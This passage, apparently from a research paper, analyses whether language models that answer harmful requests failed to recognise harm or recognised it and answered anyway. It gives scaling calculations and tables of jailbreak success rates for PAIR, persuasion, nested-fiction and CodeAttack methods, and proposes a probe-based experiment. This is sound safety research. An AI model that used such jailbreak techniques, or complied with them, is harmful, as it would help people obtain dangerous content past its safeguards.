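Many apparent execution failures may be cases where the probe responded to a prompt's topic rather than its harmfulness. The description of the *SafeDepth* probe doesn't specify its harmless prompts or how many of them had a positive danger reading. In Schwarz's disguised pairs, a threshold that caught 95% of harmful requests also flagged most of their harmless counterparts. If most harmless counterparts of the 62 prompts would also get positive readings, the positive readings on those 62 would be weak evidence that the model recognised harm.

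Some harms also depend on facts the model may not know. For example, mixing two cleaning products is dangerous only if they react to produce a toxic gas. A model that doesn't know about the reaction can't represent the danger, however well it has learned to refuse. The requests in benchmarks such as AdvBench are openly harmful, so they reveal little about this failure. The failure should become less common in larger models, since Wu and Wei found that true and false statements become easier to separate with size. Smaller models can also fail to recognise harm in a lower-resource language because they don't identify the goal of the request.

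### What happens as models grow

The claim that larger models increasingly fail to act on what they recognise can mean two things. Let r be the share of harmful requests that a model recognises, a the share of recognised requests it answers, and u the share of unrecognised requests it answers. Execution failures then make up this share of all failures:

S = ra / [ra + (1 − r)u].

If r rises while a and u stay the same, S must rise. A model that recognised every harmful request would have only execution failures, even if it failed just once. Larger models are worse at acting on recognition only if a rises, and a rise in S alone doesn't show that.

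The figures that Han and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-Omni allow a rough calculation, with recognition measured by follow-up questions and every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as an answer:

| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests understood (r) | 31% | 47% |
| Understood requests answered (a) | 77% | 70% |
| Other requests answered (u) | 91% | 82% |
| Share of answered requests that the model understood (S) | 28% | 43% |

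The larger model was better at refusing requests it recognised as harmful, yet a larger share of its failures were execution failures. If a and u had stayed at their 3B values, S would still have risen to 43%, so better recognition accounts for nearly all of the increase. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show how easily a rise in S could be mistaken for worse execution.

Other comparisons within a model family lack one of the necessary measurements. Mao and colleagues found harmful-answer rates on WildJailbreak of 38.8%, 34.0% and 35.2% for Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B. Warnings made up 58% to 59% of the overrides at every size. The larger models do not appear to override their judgement more often, but Mao and colleagues measured recognition only by whether the model wrote down a risk. Cao and colleagues had internal readings for the same three sizes, but their requests were too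 easy to reveal a trend in recognition.

Chua and colleagues state that larger models comply more with jailbreaks. Their own scores for the original models, on the same scale from 0 to 1, support this in only one of two families:

| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.605 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.655 | 0.788 | 0.728 | 0.647 |
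| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.637 | 0.208 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.688 | 0.417 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.523 |

Only CodeAttack was more successful against the larger model in both families. This may be because larger models are better at the programming task that contains the request. Without harm readings for each attack at both sizes, it is impossible to say whether they also recognised that their output was harmful.

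Comparisons across model families are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. In Bugaud's study, the 70B Llama model gave harmful guidance least often (16.0%) and the 12B Mistral model most often (57.4%), but the models also differed in their training data and safety training.

### The missing experiment

A proper test could start from the protocol for comparing probes, with base models from two families. Researchers would give every model the same refusal training, so that differences in safety training couldn't affect the results. The training would follow a written policy that makes clear which answers count as failures. The test requests would be matched pairs, in plain and disguised versions. A separate set would contain requests whose harm depends on a fact, and researchers would also check whether each model knows that fact.

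Researchers would then sort the replies to harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals because of harm from statements that the model lacks the means to help. This distinction matters here because small models can do less. Automated sorting seems reliable enough, since two judge models used by Cao and colleagues agreed 98.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

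To measure recognition, the researchers would fit a probe at the request's last token and set its threshold to flag the same share f of harmless twins in every model. The probe's accuracy also changes with size, so they would need to correct for it. If it flags a share t of requests that the model demonstrably recognises, and a share F of the harmful requests it answers, the estimated share of those answers given despite recognition is

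S = (F − f) / (t − f).

With f = 5%, t = 90% and F = 60%, S is 65%. Without this correction, a better probe on the larger model could make execution failures appear to increase. The estimate assumes that the probe works equally well on recognised requests whether the model answers or refuses them. Asking each model to judge both members of a pair, with neutral labels such as A and B, would provide a check.

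Finally, the researchers would take the disguised requests that each model answered and restore one signal at a time to its level for the plain version. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. Restoring the harm signal should repair comprehension failures, and restoring only the refusal signal should repair execution failures. About 1,000 recognised requests per model would be enough to measure an answer rate of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point. This answer rate, *a*, would have to rise with size in both families to support the claim that larger models are worse at acting on what they recognise.
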